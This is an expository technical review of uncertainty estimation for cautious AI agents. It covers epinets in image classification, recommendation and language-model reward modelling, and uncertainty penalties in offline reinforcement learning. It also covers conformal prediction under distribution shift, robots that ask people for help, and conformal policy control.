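In their main experiment, on ImageNet, Osband and colleagues attached epinets to trained image classifiers of four sizes and compared them with ensembles of up to 100 separately trained copies of the smallest classifier. The epinet's trainable part had a single hidden layer of 50 units.

On single images, the epinet made almost no difference to the error rate or the log loss. On joint predictions, it had a much lower log loss than the ensemble of 100, although the network and epinet together had fewer weights than two members of that ensemble. It also beat SNGP, dropout and two other single-network methods, even after Osband and colleagues tuned those methods for joint log loss. Results were similar on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and synthetic data.

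In ten unrelated photographs, the label of one gives little information about the others, so joint predictions barely differ from separate ones. To measure joint log loss on batches where they do differ, Osband and colleagues drew each batch of ten by sampling repeatedly from a random pair of images. The same photograph therefore appears several times in a batch, always with the same label. Suppose a network gives the right label a probability of 60% and the photograph appears five times. An ordinary network's joint probability for the five labels is 0.6⁵, or about 0.08, for a log loss of 2.55. If an epinet gives the right label a probability of 1 under 60% of its indices and 0 under the rest, its joint probability is still 0.6 and its log loss is 0.51.

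The epinet's improvement is justified here because its uncertainty about the photograph is epistemic. But a network can get much of the same improvement by representing its uncertainty about labels as ignorance instead of chance, without getting any better at identifying which photographs it will misclassify. A cautious agent depends on that ability.

### The test under distribution shift

In *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts*, Lu, Osband and colleagues (2022) tested the same trained networks on three sets of altered or unusual images. ImageNet-A contains photographs of known classes, selected because they fooled a standard classifier. ImageNet-C contains the ordinary test images with 16 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. ImageNet-O contains images of objects outside the training classes. The table compares the epinet with its base network.

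| Test images | Ordinary predictions | Joint predictions |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Similar accuracy, below 10%; better calibration; slightly lower log loss | Much lower log loss |
| ImageNet-C | Similar error rate; slightly better calibration; no improvement in log loss | Much lower log loss |
| ImageNet-O | Slightly better detection, but little better than chance | Not measured, since no label is correct |

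Ensembles of up to 30 networks did worse than the epinet on most of these measures. Temperature scaling tuned on ordinary ImageNet images never helped the epinet much, and made the epinet's predictions worse on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-C.

Of the three, ImageNet-O is closest to the problem a cautious agent faces. The base networks and ensembles assigned higher confidence to unknown objects than to familiar ones, and the epinet barely distinguished the two. Lu and colleagues describe epinets as "far from the complete solution" and suggest that the network needs a stronger prior, perhaps from altered training images, to learn that unfamiliar inputs exist.

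The score in that test was the top class probability after averaging predictions over 1,000 indices. Averaging discards the information the epinet was built to provide, which is how much the prediction changes from one index to the next. Lu and colleagues did not report whether that variation would have detected the unknown objects. Their experiment is good evidence that an epinet does not fix ordinary confidence scores, but it does not show how well the epinet's epistemic uncertainty works under distribution shift.

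### Systems that seek out uncertainty

The largest applications use the index for exploration. An agent can do Thompson sampling by drawing one index and taking the action predicted to be best under it. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* reports that, in bandit problems and small reinforcement learning tasks, networks with better joint predictions tended to produce better decisions, and that an epinet matched large ensembles with far less computation.

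Jeon and colleagues applied this method to Facebook Reels, Meta's short-video service. New videos have little viewing history, and a greedy recommender, which always picks the highest estimate, may never show a video it has underestimated. For five days, about 12 million users received recommendations chosen with an epinet, and a similar number received them from the existing greedy system. Both systems only proposed videos, which then competed with proposals from other sources. Among videos with fewer than 10,000 impressions, the epinet raised total impressions by 17%, with the largest increases for the newest videos. Likes and complete views per impression also rose for these videos.

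The comparison does not isolate the effect of uncertainty, because Meta's engineers added both the epinet and a second network that the existing system lacked. This second network combined information about users and videos, so some of the improvement may have come from better predictions.

Language-model developers have used the same idea to choose which questions to ask people. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes using an epistemic neural network to select the most uncertain examples for fine-tuning, which achieved the same performance with half the data. Google DeepMind has since applied the approach to reward models.

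In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) attached ten small heads to Gemini Nano, a small language model. They penalized each head for moving far from its random starting weights. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing reward models that estimate uncertainty, recommends the same penalty to keep heads from becoming too alike. Gemini Nano generated 100 responses to each prompt. The agent picked a head at random and took the response it rated highest, then kept picking heads at random until one rated a different response highest. A simulator, built from a larger model trained on human preferences, chose between the two responses.

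With about 3,000 comparisons, this method matched the performance that choosing pairs of responses at random reached with 30,000. The heads' log loss on single comparisons was similar to that of a reward model without uncertainty, but their joint log loss was much lower. Another method, which chose the pair whose outcome was most uncertain, learned quickly at first and then fell behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it used up comparisons on responses already known to be poor.

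In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) used a Gemma model with nine billion parameters. Their reward model had one main head and 100 small trainable heads, each paired with a fixed random prior network. Together these added less than 5% to the number of parameters. For each prompt, the language model wrote 16 responses, and the algorithm selected the pair on which the 100 heads' predicted preferences varied most. When the prompt asked for the sentiment of a comment, for instance, the algorithm paired "positive" with "Neutral." The model had also written "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", but a choice between those two would have provided no information.

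With fewer than 20,000 labels, the language model matched the performance of a standard method trained on 200,000, a measured reduction of more than tenfold. The often-quoted thousandfold reduction is an extrapolation that nobody has tested. Asghari and colleagues fitted a curve to each method's results and extended both curves, which predict that the model would match the standard method's performance on a billion labels with only a million.

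Even the tenfold saving is only partly due to uncertainty. The standard method collected all its labels on responses from the original model, while the new method updated the language model after every 64 labels. The new method also added a small positive constant to each training signal, which stopped performance from collapsing late in training. Asghari and colleagues credit both the continual updating and the choice of uncertain pairs with large gains. As in the 2024 study, no people took part. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro both supplied the labels and scored the results, so the experiment could not detect responses that scored well but that people would have disliked.

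All of these systems seek out uncertainty, so their success does not show that an agent could use the same estimates to avoid danger. When the heads wrongly agree about a response, the system misses one useful question, but a cautious agent will take an irreversible action if its heads wrongly agree that the action is safe. Choosing the most uncertain pair also requires only a rough ranking, not uncertainty on the right scale. Each answer then corrects the estimate that prompted the question, while an agent that learns offline gets no such correction.

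### Caution in offline reinforcement learning

*Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Chenreddy and Delage, 2026) uses an epinet to make an agent cautious. The paper starts from a weakness of taking the minimum over an ensemble of value networks. The minimum treats each action separately, as if every action could have its worst plausible value at the same time, even when the networks show that one action is bad only if another is good.

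Their epinet outputs a value for every action in a state. They make its output linear in the index, so the values have a normal distribution with a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ that the network gives directly, with no need to draw indices. The agent considers all lists of values q inside an ellipsoid around the mean:

(q − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (q − μ) ≤ Υ²

The radius Υ is set so that the ellipsoid contains a chosen share of the distribution, such as 90%. If π lists the probabilities with which the policy takes each action, its worst value within the ellipsoid is

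πᵀμ − Υ·√(πᵀΣπ)

This is a lower confidence bound for the whole policy. Suppose two actions each have an estimated value of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. A 90% ellipsoid for two actions has a radius of 2.15, so a policy that always takes one of them scores −1.15. A policy that takes each half the time scores −0.52 if the two errors are independent, but −1.15 if they always move together. The rule therefore favors policies that divide their choices among actions with independent errors. This makes sense when the goal is average reward, but it offers little protection if either action might cause an irreversible disaster.

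Chenreddy and Delage tested the method on recordings from policies with different attitudes to risk, which leave systematic gaps in the data. For example, if a cautious operator always replaces a machine early, there is no record of what happens when it keeps running. The table gives average scores on two simulated control tasks, balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft, where a reference policy scores 100.

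| Task | Recorded steps | Ensemble minimum | Ellipsoid from ensemble | Ellipsoid from epinet | Policy that made the recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole | 1,000 | 76 | 79 | 77 | 90 |
| Pole | 10,000 | 96 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Pole | 100,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Spacecraft | 1,000 | 69 | 97 | 97 | 89 |
| Spacecraft | 10,000 | 93 | 101 | 102 | 89 |
| Spacecraft | 100,000 | 98 | 104 | 106 | 89 |

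The ellipsoid helped most when data were scarce, especially in the spacecraft task. But an ellipsoid computed from an ordinary ensemble did about as well as one from the epinet, so the epinet's only advantage was needing less computation. With only 1,000 steps of the pole task, every method did worse than the policy that made the recordings. The epinet version ranked among the top three methods on each of five Atari games.

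Training can also remove the method's caution. It fits the predictions at every index to the same pessimistic target, and the loss is lowest when they all match it exactly. The ellipsoid then shrinks to a point and the penalty disappears. Chenreddy and Delage note this risk and recommend safeguards such as a prior or stopping training early. Ghasemipour and colleagues showed that, in ensembles, shared targets can also turn a penalty on an uncertain action into a bonus. High scores don't rule out either problem, because they don't measure whether the ellipsoid contains the true values as often as its 90% setting implies.

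### An attempt to reduce hallucination

Language models often state falsehoods fluently, a failure known as hallucination. In *Reducing LLM Hallucinations Using Epistemic Neural Networks*, Verma, Tran and colleagues (2023) attached an epinet to a frozen seven-billion-parameter Llama-2 model to try to reduce hallucination. They combined it with DoLa, an existing technique that favours words whose probability rises between an early layer and the last one. They trained the epinet to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) on about 67,000 tokens of web text.

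Training succeeded in that the loss fell close to zero. Verma and colleagues then tested the model on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions. The table gives scores on two multiple-choice versions, one with a single best answer and one with several correct answers.

| Model | Single best answer | Several correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.285 | 0.434 |
| Llama-2 with DoLa | 0.312 | 0.621 |
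| With DoLa and epinet, 1 pass through the data | 0.313 | 0.611 |
| With DoLa and epinet, 50 passes | 0.251 | 0.481 |
| With DoLa and epinet, 100 passes | 0.273 | 0.385 |

After one pass the epinet had changed almost nothing, and further training made the answers worse. After 100 passes, the model scored below the original Llama-2 on both versions. Verma and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, since they trained on only 600 short passages, the most their software could handle.

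A larger dataset might have prevented the decline, but the epinet had little chance to help because the model had to answer every question. The epinet could affect the score only by changing the model's answers, and on ImageNet, too, an epinet barely changed ordinary predictions. A cautious agent would use an epinet to decline the questions on which its predictions varied most between indices, but Verma and colleagues did not let the model do this.

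## Conformal prediction: sets with a guaranteed error rate

Conformal prediction turns the output of any trained predictor into a set of possible outcomes that contains the true one with a chosen probability. It needs only the predictor's output and no retraining, so it works with a single network, an ensemble or a language model whose weights the engineers can't inspect. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed it in the late 1990s. The guarantee holds for any data distribution and any predictor, however inaccurate, as long as the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable.

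### Split conformal prediction

The most common version is called split conformal prediction because it sets aside some labelled cases that the predictor did not train on. Suppose a network predicts how many days patients will stay in hospital, and engineers want intervals that miss the true value at most 10% of the time. They proceed as follows:

1. Run the network on 99 patients whose length of stay is known.
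2. Record the size of each error, |y − ŷ|, where ŷ is the prediction and y the true value.
3. Sort the errors and take the 90th smallest as the margin q.
4. For each new patient, report the interval from ŷ − q to ŷ + q.

If the 90th smallest error is 3.5 days and the network predicts a stay of 6 days, the interval runs from 2.5 to 9.5 days. With n calibration cases and an error rate of α, the margin is the k-th smallest error, where

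k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. If k is larger than n, the margin is infinite. An error rate of 10% requires at least 9 calibration cases, and an error rate of 0.1% requires at least 999.

For a classifier, engineers replace the error with a nonconformity score, which is higher for labels that fit the network's output less well. The simplest score is 1 minus the label's probability. If the margin is 0.85, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 15%. An X-ray with probabilities of 60% for pneumonia, 30% for tuberculosis and 10% for healthy then gets the set {pneumonia, tuberculosis}. Another score, APS (adaptive prediction sets), adds up the probabilities of the labels that rank above the one being scored. It gives larger sets but spreads coverage more evenly over easy and hard classes. A variant, RAPS, adds a penalty that keeps the sets small.

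### Why the coverage holds

Call the calibration errors s₁ to s₉₉ and the new patient's error s₁₀₀. If the cases are exchangeable, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. (Ties can only raise coverage.) The interval contains the true value exactly when the new error is among the 90 smallest:

P(s₁₀₀ ≤ q) = P(rank of s₁₀₀ ≤ 90) = 90/100

For other values of n, the same argument gives a coverage of k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α. *C-GRPO* (Fayyazi, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) proves that the coverage exceeds 1 − α by at most 1/(n + 1) when there are no ties. The proof does not depend on the network's accuracy. A less accurate network has larger errors, which make the intervals wider but leave the coverage unchanged.

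The 90% coverage is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new patients. Coverage with any one calibration set may be higher or lower. Across calibration sets, it follows a beta distribution (Kasa and Taylor, 2023, *Empirically Validating Conformal Prediction on Modern Vision Architectures Under Distribution Shift*), with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points for 99 calibration cases and about 1 for 999.

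### An average over cases

A 90% coverage guarantee can hold even if the intervals always contain the true value for the nine patients in ten who have a routine illness and never for the tenth, who has a rare disease. The guarantee applies only to the average over all patients, which statisticians call marginal coverage. Conditional coverage would mean 90% for every kind of input separately, but *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) cites proofs that no finite sample can guarantee it.

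Coverage for individual classes can be far below overall coverage. Kasa and Taylor tested three networks with three scores each on PlantNet-300K, a collection of photographs of about 1,080 plant species, most of them rare. Overall coverage was 90% in every case, but between 43% and 74% of the species had coverage below 90%. Calibrating a separate margin for each species cut this share to 2% for one network, but its sets then contained 644 species on average. *Are foundation models for computer vision good conformal predictors?* (Fillioux, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2024) compared four networks on ImageNet, where classes are much more balanced. All four had 90% coverage overall, but their coverage on the worst class was between 41% and 56%.

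A constant margin also doesn't help an agent choose between actions, because subtracting the same amount from every estimate leaves their ranking unchanged. Engineers can make the margin vary by dividing each calibration error by the model's uncertainty estimate σ(x), such as the spread of an ensemble, and taking the 90th smallest ratio as q. The interval is then ŷ ± q·σ(x), and its lower end is a lower confidence bound whose multiplier is calculated from data instead of guessed. But σ(x) still determines which actions get the larger penalties. If feature collapse gives an unfamiliar action the same σ(x) as a familiar one, both get the same margin even after calibration.

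### From a set to an action

An agent can use a prediction set by choosing the action with the best worst case among the outcomes in the set. Writing C(x) for the set and u(a, y) for the payoff of action a when the outcome is y, this max-min rule is

a(x) = argmax_a min over y in C(x) of u(a, y)

Suppose a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient who may be ill.

| Action | Payoff if ill | Payoff if healthy | Worst case in {ill, healthy} | Worst case in {healthy} |
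|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat | 7 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Do not treat | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Under the max-min rule, a doctor treats the patient whenever "ill" is in the set, even if the chance of illness is only 20%. The set {ill, healthy} therefore leads to treatment, while {healthy} does not. A doctor who maximized the expected payoff would treat only if the chance of illness were above 36%.

Kiyani and colleagues proved that this rule suits an agent that maximizes its value at risk, the payoff it can count on outside the worst share α of cases. Formally, the agent chooses a policy a and a guaranteed payoff ν for each input so as to maximize the average of ν(X), subject to

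P(u(a(X), Y) ≥ ν(X)) ≥ 1 − α

If the agent knows only the sets and their coverage, and α is below one half, the max-min rule gives the best result under the least favourable data distribution consistent with that coverage. Kiyani and colleagues also proved that, for this goal, sets designed with the payoffs in mind work as well as full probability distributions, even though they carry less information. Such sets spread the permitted errors unevenly. Dropping "ill" from a patient's set raises the guaranteed payoff from 6 to 10, but it lowers coverage by 5 percentage points for a patient with a 5% chance of illness and by 30 points for one with a 30% chance. The best sets therefore drop "ill" for the lowest-risk patients first.

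Their algorithm, risk-averse calibration, estimates these sets from a network's probabilities and uses calibration data to tune one number that controls how much coverage to give up. They tested it on chest X-rays with four diagnoses and four possible actions. An agent that maximized the expected payoff under recalibrated probabilities chose to take no action for more than 60% of COVID-19 patients. Under the experiment's payoffs, that choice is best only if the predicted chance of a normal X-ray is above about 54%, so the network must have misjudged most of these patients. With α at 2%, risk-averse calibration made this error for less than 10% of COVID-19 patients, and the average payoff over all patients fell by less than 5%.

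Value at risk does not depend on how bad the excluded outcomes are, so an agent that faces rare disasters needs either a very small α, with enough calibration cases to support it, or a different criterion such as conditional value at risk.

### A guarantee for each action

The guarantee holds on average across actions as well as patients. Suppose an agent recommends surgery for 100 of 1,000 patients and medication for the rest. Surgery falls short of its guaranteed payoff for 70 patients and medication for 27. The overall failure rate is 9.7%, within the permitted 10%, but the failure rate for surgery is 70%.

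Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee*, require the guarantee to hold separately for every action:

P(u(a(X), Y) ≥ ν(X) | a(X) = a) ≥ 1 − α for every action a

Sorting the calibration patients by action and calibrating each group separately doesn't guarantee an error rate for each action, because calibration changes who is in each group. Changing the margin changes the prediction sets, which changes who gets surgery. Zhu and colleagues solve this by tuning a separate threshold for each action and correcting for the finite sample. In tests on two real datasets, their method missed the true outcome less often for each action than ordinary conformal methods did, and its average payoff was competitive.

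With the stronger guarantee, the best sets no longer always lead to the best policy. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a specialized action that is excellent for a few easy cases and poor for all others. An unrestricted policy could reserve it for the easy cases, but uncertainty about borderline cases may force a set-based policy to choose a safe default instead. The theory also covers only a finite list of actions, so it would not apply directly to a continuous choice such as a drug dose. And the guarantee for surgery is still an average over everyone who gets surgery, so it may fail for a particular kind of patient.

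### Coverage after a shift

Coverage falls if errors grow after calibration. For example, if errors are normally distributed, a margin of 1.645 standard deviations gives 90% coverage. If a new scanner doubles the standard deviation, the same margin is only 0.82 standard deviations, and coverage falls to about 59% while the intervals stay the same width.

Kasa and Taylor measured such losses by calibrating networks on ordinary ImageNet photographs and then applying the same margins to other images of the same classes. The table shows coverage for ResNet-50, an older convolutional network, and ViT-B, a transformer, with the average number of labels per set in brackets.

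| Test images | ResNet-50, simple score | ResNet-50, APS | ViT-B, simple score | ViT-B, APS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 90% (2.1) | 90% (9.1) | 90% (1.2) | 90% (4.6) |
| Drawings, cartoons and other renderings | 50% (3.4) | 71% (26.6) | 58% (1.0) | 84% (27.5) |
| Photographs that fooled a ResNet-50 | 3% (3.1) | 20% (16.1) | 49% (1.2) | 80% (16.4) |

The 3% in the last row, for ImageNet-A, overstates the problem because images were included only if a ResNet-50 had misclassified them. But coverage also fell on new photographs collected to match the original ones as closely as possible, to between 77% and 84% for the simple score and RAPS. Fillioux and colleagues tested newer pretrained networks on shifted versions of ImageNet and found that APS nearly maintained its coverage but produced much larger sets, while the simple score and RAPS often fell short.

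An agent may not be able to detect a shift from the size of its sets. With the simple score, the ViT-B's sets became slightly smaller on the renderings. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) reports the same effect on CIFAR-10 images with altered appearance and added noise. With a target of 80%, coverage was 76% under the mildest shift and 30% under the strongest, yet the average set shrank from 0.91 labels to 0.83. Reaching 80% under the strongest shift would have taken about five labels. On CIFAR-100, coverage fell to 56%. An average below one means some sets were empty because no label had a low enough score. The max-min rule gives no answer for an empty set, and a cautious agent should treat one as a reason to defer.

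Language models also lose coverage on harder questions. Fayyazi and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, and used problems from the same collection to calibrate answer sets with a target coverage of 88%. Coverage was 87.9% on new GSM8K problems, 83.6% on algebra problems, 76.8% on a broader set of difficult mathematics problems and 70.4% on graduate-level science questions.

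Coverage can fall even when the questions and the trained model stay the same. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, varied two settings that operators often change, temperature, which divides the logits, and quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits to save memory. They ran eight language models on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, with 4-bit weights and a temperature of 0.5. For a target of 90%, coverage averaged 90.2% when calibration used the same settings and 63.9% when it used others, with a worst case of 50.8%.

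Temperature alone can do this. For example, two answers with logits of 2 and 1 have probabilities of 73% and 27% at a temperature of 1, but 88% and 12% at 0.5. A rule that keeps every answer above 20% therefore drops the second answer at the lower temperature, even though it may be the right one. The effect varied widely between models and datasets, and some mismatches raised coverage above the target.

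### Reweighting the calibration cases

If the new inputs differ from the calibration inputs in a known way, engineers can give more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new ones. Each case gets the weight

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

which says how much more common such inputs have become. If severe cases made up 20% of the old patients and make up 50% of the new ones, each severe case counts 2.5 times and each mild one 0.625 times. The margin is the smallest q for which

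Σ_{i: s_i ≤ q} w_i / (w_new + Σ_i w_i) ≥ 1 − α

where w_new is the weight of the new case. If even the largest calibration error falls short, the margin is infinite. With 99 calibration cases whose weights sum to 99, this happens when w_new is above 11. The interval then tells a cautious agent that the calibration data contain too few similar cases.

This repair assumes covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the relation between inputs and outcomes does not. It also requires weights, which engineers usually have to estimate from a sample of new inputs, and this is difficult for images and text. If they estimate the weights from a backbone's features, feature collapse can make an unfamiliar input look common.

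Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, simplify the problem by assuming that the new data are a different mixture of known groups. A second network estimates which group an input belongs to, and the method weights each group's calibration scores accordingly. The guarantee holds despite errors in these estimates if they are right on average for the new mixture. On 100 random mixtures of 26 groups of ImageNet images, the method kept coverage at the 95% target, while ordinary conformal prediction fell below it on some mixtures. A version without group labels weights calibration cases by how similar their features are to those of the new input. It reached the target on most mixtures but has no comparable guarantee. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) applies a similar idea to prompts and reports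 better coverage than the standard method when the subject of the questions changes. None of these methods can find a suitable weight for a kind of input absent from the calibration data.

Siahkali and colleagues studied shifts that change how each class looks, as a new camera might. Reweighting is generally not enough here, because the probability of a label given an image can also change. The new images had no labels, so they used the classifier's own answers where it was confident and random labels elsewhere. The random labels tend to have high scores, which raise the margin. Under the strongest shift on CIFAR-10, coverage rose from 30% to 78%. On MNIST it rose only from 24% to 53%, and under a mild shift on CIFAR-100 the sets contained 15 labels when 6 would have been enough. Their theorem guarantees the target coverage minus an allowance for the classifier's errors and the size of the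 shift.

### Adjusting the margin online

When true outcomes arrive soon after each prediction, an agent can correct its margin as it goes. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced a simple rule for this in 2021. The agent keeps a working error rate α_t, which it uses to set the margin at step t, and updates it after every outcome:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − miss_t)

Here α is the target error rate, γ is a step size, and miss_t is 1 if the last set missed the true outcome and 0 otherwise. With a target of 10% and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the working rate α_t by 0.009, which enlarges the next set, and a hit raises α_t by 0.001, so nine hits offset one miss. If α_t falls below zero, the next set includes every possible outcome.

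The rule does not require exchangeable data. For any sequence of outcomes, the share of misses over T steps differs from α by at most about 1/(γT). With γ = 0.01, that is 10 percentage points after 1,000 steps and 1 point after 10,000. But the bound applies only to the long-run average. It counts a run of misses after a sudden shift the same as misses spread over years, and later caution can't undo an irreversible action. The rule also assumes that the agent learns the outcome of every case, including those in which it defers.

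### Margins for a bounded shift

Engineers who know only a bound on the size of a shift can widen the margin in advance. Suppose the old and new distributions differ by at most ε in total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event. Coverage then falls by at most ε, so calibrating for 95% still gives at least 90% after a shift of 0.05. If ε is as large as the allowed error rate α, only an infinite margin guarantees the target coverage under every possible shift of that size.

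The bound's reliability depends on the estimate of ε. Fayyazi and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.29 between the school mathematics problems and the graduate science questions, which gave a lower limit of 58.5% on coverage, well below the measured 70.4%. But they based the estimate on a few features, such as how often the model solved the questions and how much the length of its answers varied. Anyone could tell the two kinds of question apart at a glance, so the true distance is close to 1, where the theorem guarantees nothing. The relevant quantity is how far the distribution of scores has moved, and measuring that requires correct answers to the new questions.

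Another kind of limit is a list of the conditions that might occur. Engineers calibrate a margin for each condition and always use the largest. Doula and Mühlhäuser propose this for language-model settings, where it is practical because operators can rerun the same calibration questions under every setting they intend to use. The largest margin guarantees the target coverage for each setting on the list, even if nobody knows which one is in use, but it makes the sets larger than necessary under most settings. When Wang and colleagues used the margin of the hardest image group, coverage on the test mixtures was far above the 95% target, so a cautious agent would defer many decisions unnecessarily.

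## Conformal methods when the agent's actions change the data

An agent can invalidate its own conformal margins by acting on them. Engineers calibrate the margins on cases that arose under an earlier policy. When the agent uses the margins to choose actions, it encounters different cases, where prediction errors may be larger than any in the calibration data. The old and new cases are then not exchangeable, so the coverage guarantee no longer holds, even if nothing else in the environment changes.

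### How calibration can make a safe system unsafe

*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example. Its system is like a vehicle that starts between 0 and 1 metres from a line it must not cross. The vehicle's model of its own controls has the direction reversed, so a command meant to move it away from the line moves it closer.

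During calibration, the vehicle always receives a weak command to approach the line, which actually moves it away, so every run is safe. The model's error stays below 1.34 in 90% of these runs, and the engineers build a new controller with this margin. To stay clear of the line by that margin, the controller commands a strong move away, but this drives the vehicle across the line, so every new run is unsafe. The largest error in each new run is at least twice the margin.

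The guarantee also fails if an agent calculates conformal sets for many candidate policies and deploys the boldest policy that looks safe. Reweighting the calibration cases can give valid sets for one policy fixed in advance. But *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that using the sets to choose the policy favours candidates whose risk the data happen to understate. This is the optimizer's curse again. Suppose 20 candidates each cause harm in 12% of cases, the limit is 10%, and engineers test each candidate on its own 100 cases. Each candidate has about a one-in-three chance of passing by causing harm in 10 cases or fewer, so at least one will almost certainly pass even though all 20 exceed the limit.

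### Robots that ask for help

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses conformal sets to decide when a robot should ask a person what to do. If someone tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave and the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one, a language model writes four possible plans. The robot's software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and the language model gives each option a probability of being correct. Split conformal prediction then keeps every option whose probability is above a calibrated threshold. If one plan is the only option left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it shows the remaining options to a person, who chooses one or stops the robot if none is right.

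In a task with several steps, the robot's actions determine what it faces next, so the steps are not exchangeable. Ren and colleagues therefore treat a whole task as one case. In the calibration data, each step follows from correct actions at the earlier steps, and the task's score is the lowest probability that the language model gave to any of the correct plans. If those probabilities are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7, the score is 0.4. The threshold calculated from these scores applies at every step.

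This avoids the loop when each step has one correct plan. As long as every set contains that plan, the sets affect only whether the robot asks, so it takes the correct action and meets the same situations as in calibration. It can meet different situations only after a set has missed the correct plan, and by then the task already counts as a failure under the guarantee.

Ren and colleagues tested the method, called KnowNo, on two real robots. One sorted toy food according to a person's partly stated preferences, with a target success rate of 75%. The other handled objects in an office kitchen, with a target of 85%. The table compares KnowNo with a simpler rule that adds up the language model's probabilities without calibration. Ren and colleagues tuned that rule in simulation so that it chose correct plans as often as KnowNo did.

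| Task and method | Correct plans | Tasks completed | Requests for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food sorting, KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Food sorting, simpler rule | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Food sorting, no help | 41% | 38% | none |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen, simpler rule | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| Kitchen, no help | 62% | 51% | none |

KnowNo met its target for choosing plans in both cases, but the kitchen robot completed only 76% of its tasks. The guarantee assumes the robot can carry out any plan it chooses, but this robot sometimes couldn't. The robots also asked for help often, and in food sorting 92% of tasks needed at least one answer from a person. When Ren and colleagues replaced the kitchen robot's language model with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the last two options on the list, the share of correct plans stayed at 87% but requests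 for help rose to 86%.

The guarantee also assumes that the person always answers correctly, that the text given to the language model describes the scene accurately, and that future tasks come from the same distribution as the calibration tasks. Ren and colleagues controlled that distribution in their experiments. They expect a deployed robot to collect its calibration data from its own user, and labelling 400 examples of multi-step tasks took them about four hours. New appliances or a new member of the household could make those labels outdated. The robot could also make them outdated itself, if the user learns from its questions to phrase instructions differently.

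### A calibrated limit on changes in behaviour

An agent that has to improve on its old policy can't keep to the old path. Conformal policy control, the method of Prinster and colleagues, instead limits how far the new policy may depart from one that is known to be safe. It uses the fact that an agent knows its own action probabilities. The agent may not know what an action will lead to, but it can calculate exactly how much more often a new policy would take that action. The method works as follows:

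1. Record cases from a safe policy π₀, noting the situation x, the action a and the loss ℓ, which might be 1 for harm and 0 otherwise.
2. Train a new policy π for high reward. The training method doesn't matter.
3. Choose a cap β on the likelihood ratio π(a|x)/π₀(a|x), which compares how often the two policies take an action. The capped policy π_β takes each action with a probability proportional to min(π(a|x), β·π₀(a|x)).
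4. Start with a very low cap, which reproduces the safe policy, and estimate the capped policy's average loss from the recorded cases. Raise the cap step by step until the estimate exceeds the limit α, and keep the last cap that passed.

Suppose a safe policy takes a bold action 10% of the time and a routine one 90%. The new policy takes the bold action 80% of the time. The bold action causes harm 20% of the time, and the routine one never does.

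| Cap β | Share of bold actions | Rate of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22 or less | 10% | 2% |
| 1 | 33% | 6.7% |
| 2 | 50% | 10% |
| 8 or more | 80% | 16% |

With a limit of 10%, the ideal cap is 2. The agent doesn't know the rates of harm, so it estimates them by giving each recorded case the weight w_i = π_β(a_i|x_i)/π₀(a_i|x_i). It also adds an imaginary case with the largest possible weight and the largest possible loss, B:

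estimated loss = (Σ w_i ℓ_i + w_max·B) / (Σ w_i + w_max)

If the records contain 1,000 cases, with 100 bold actions and 20 harms, the imaginary case lowers the cap from 2 to about 1.83. The agent then takes the bold action 48% of the time.

The agent chooses actions by rejection sampling. It draws an action from the new policy and always accepts it if its likelihood ratio is below the cap β. Otherwise it accepts the action with probability β divided by the ratio, and draws again after a rejection. With a cap of 2, it accepts every routine action and a quarter of the bold ones, which have a ratio of 8, so the two become equally common. When the cap is low, drawing from the safe policy and adjusting the acceptance rule takes fewer attempts. Rejection sampling avoids summing probabilities over every possible action, which would be impossible for long texts or protein sequences.

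The search for a cap is part of the procedure that the theorem covers, so choosing a policy this way doesn't void the guarantee. Prinster and colleagues proved that the expected loss is at most

α + max(α, B − α)·ε

where ε limits how much the chosen cap changes, in relative terms, when one calibration case replaces another. If α is 10%, B is 1 and ε is 0.05, the bound is 14.5%. When earlier rounds used several policies, the exact weights depend on every possible ordering of the data, which takes too long to calculate. The practical algorithm treats the earlier policies as a single mixture and estimates the largest weight from samples, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to it.

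### Three experiments with risk limits

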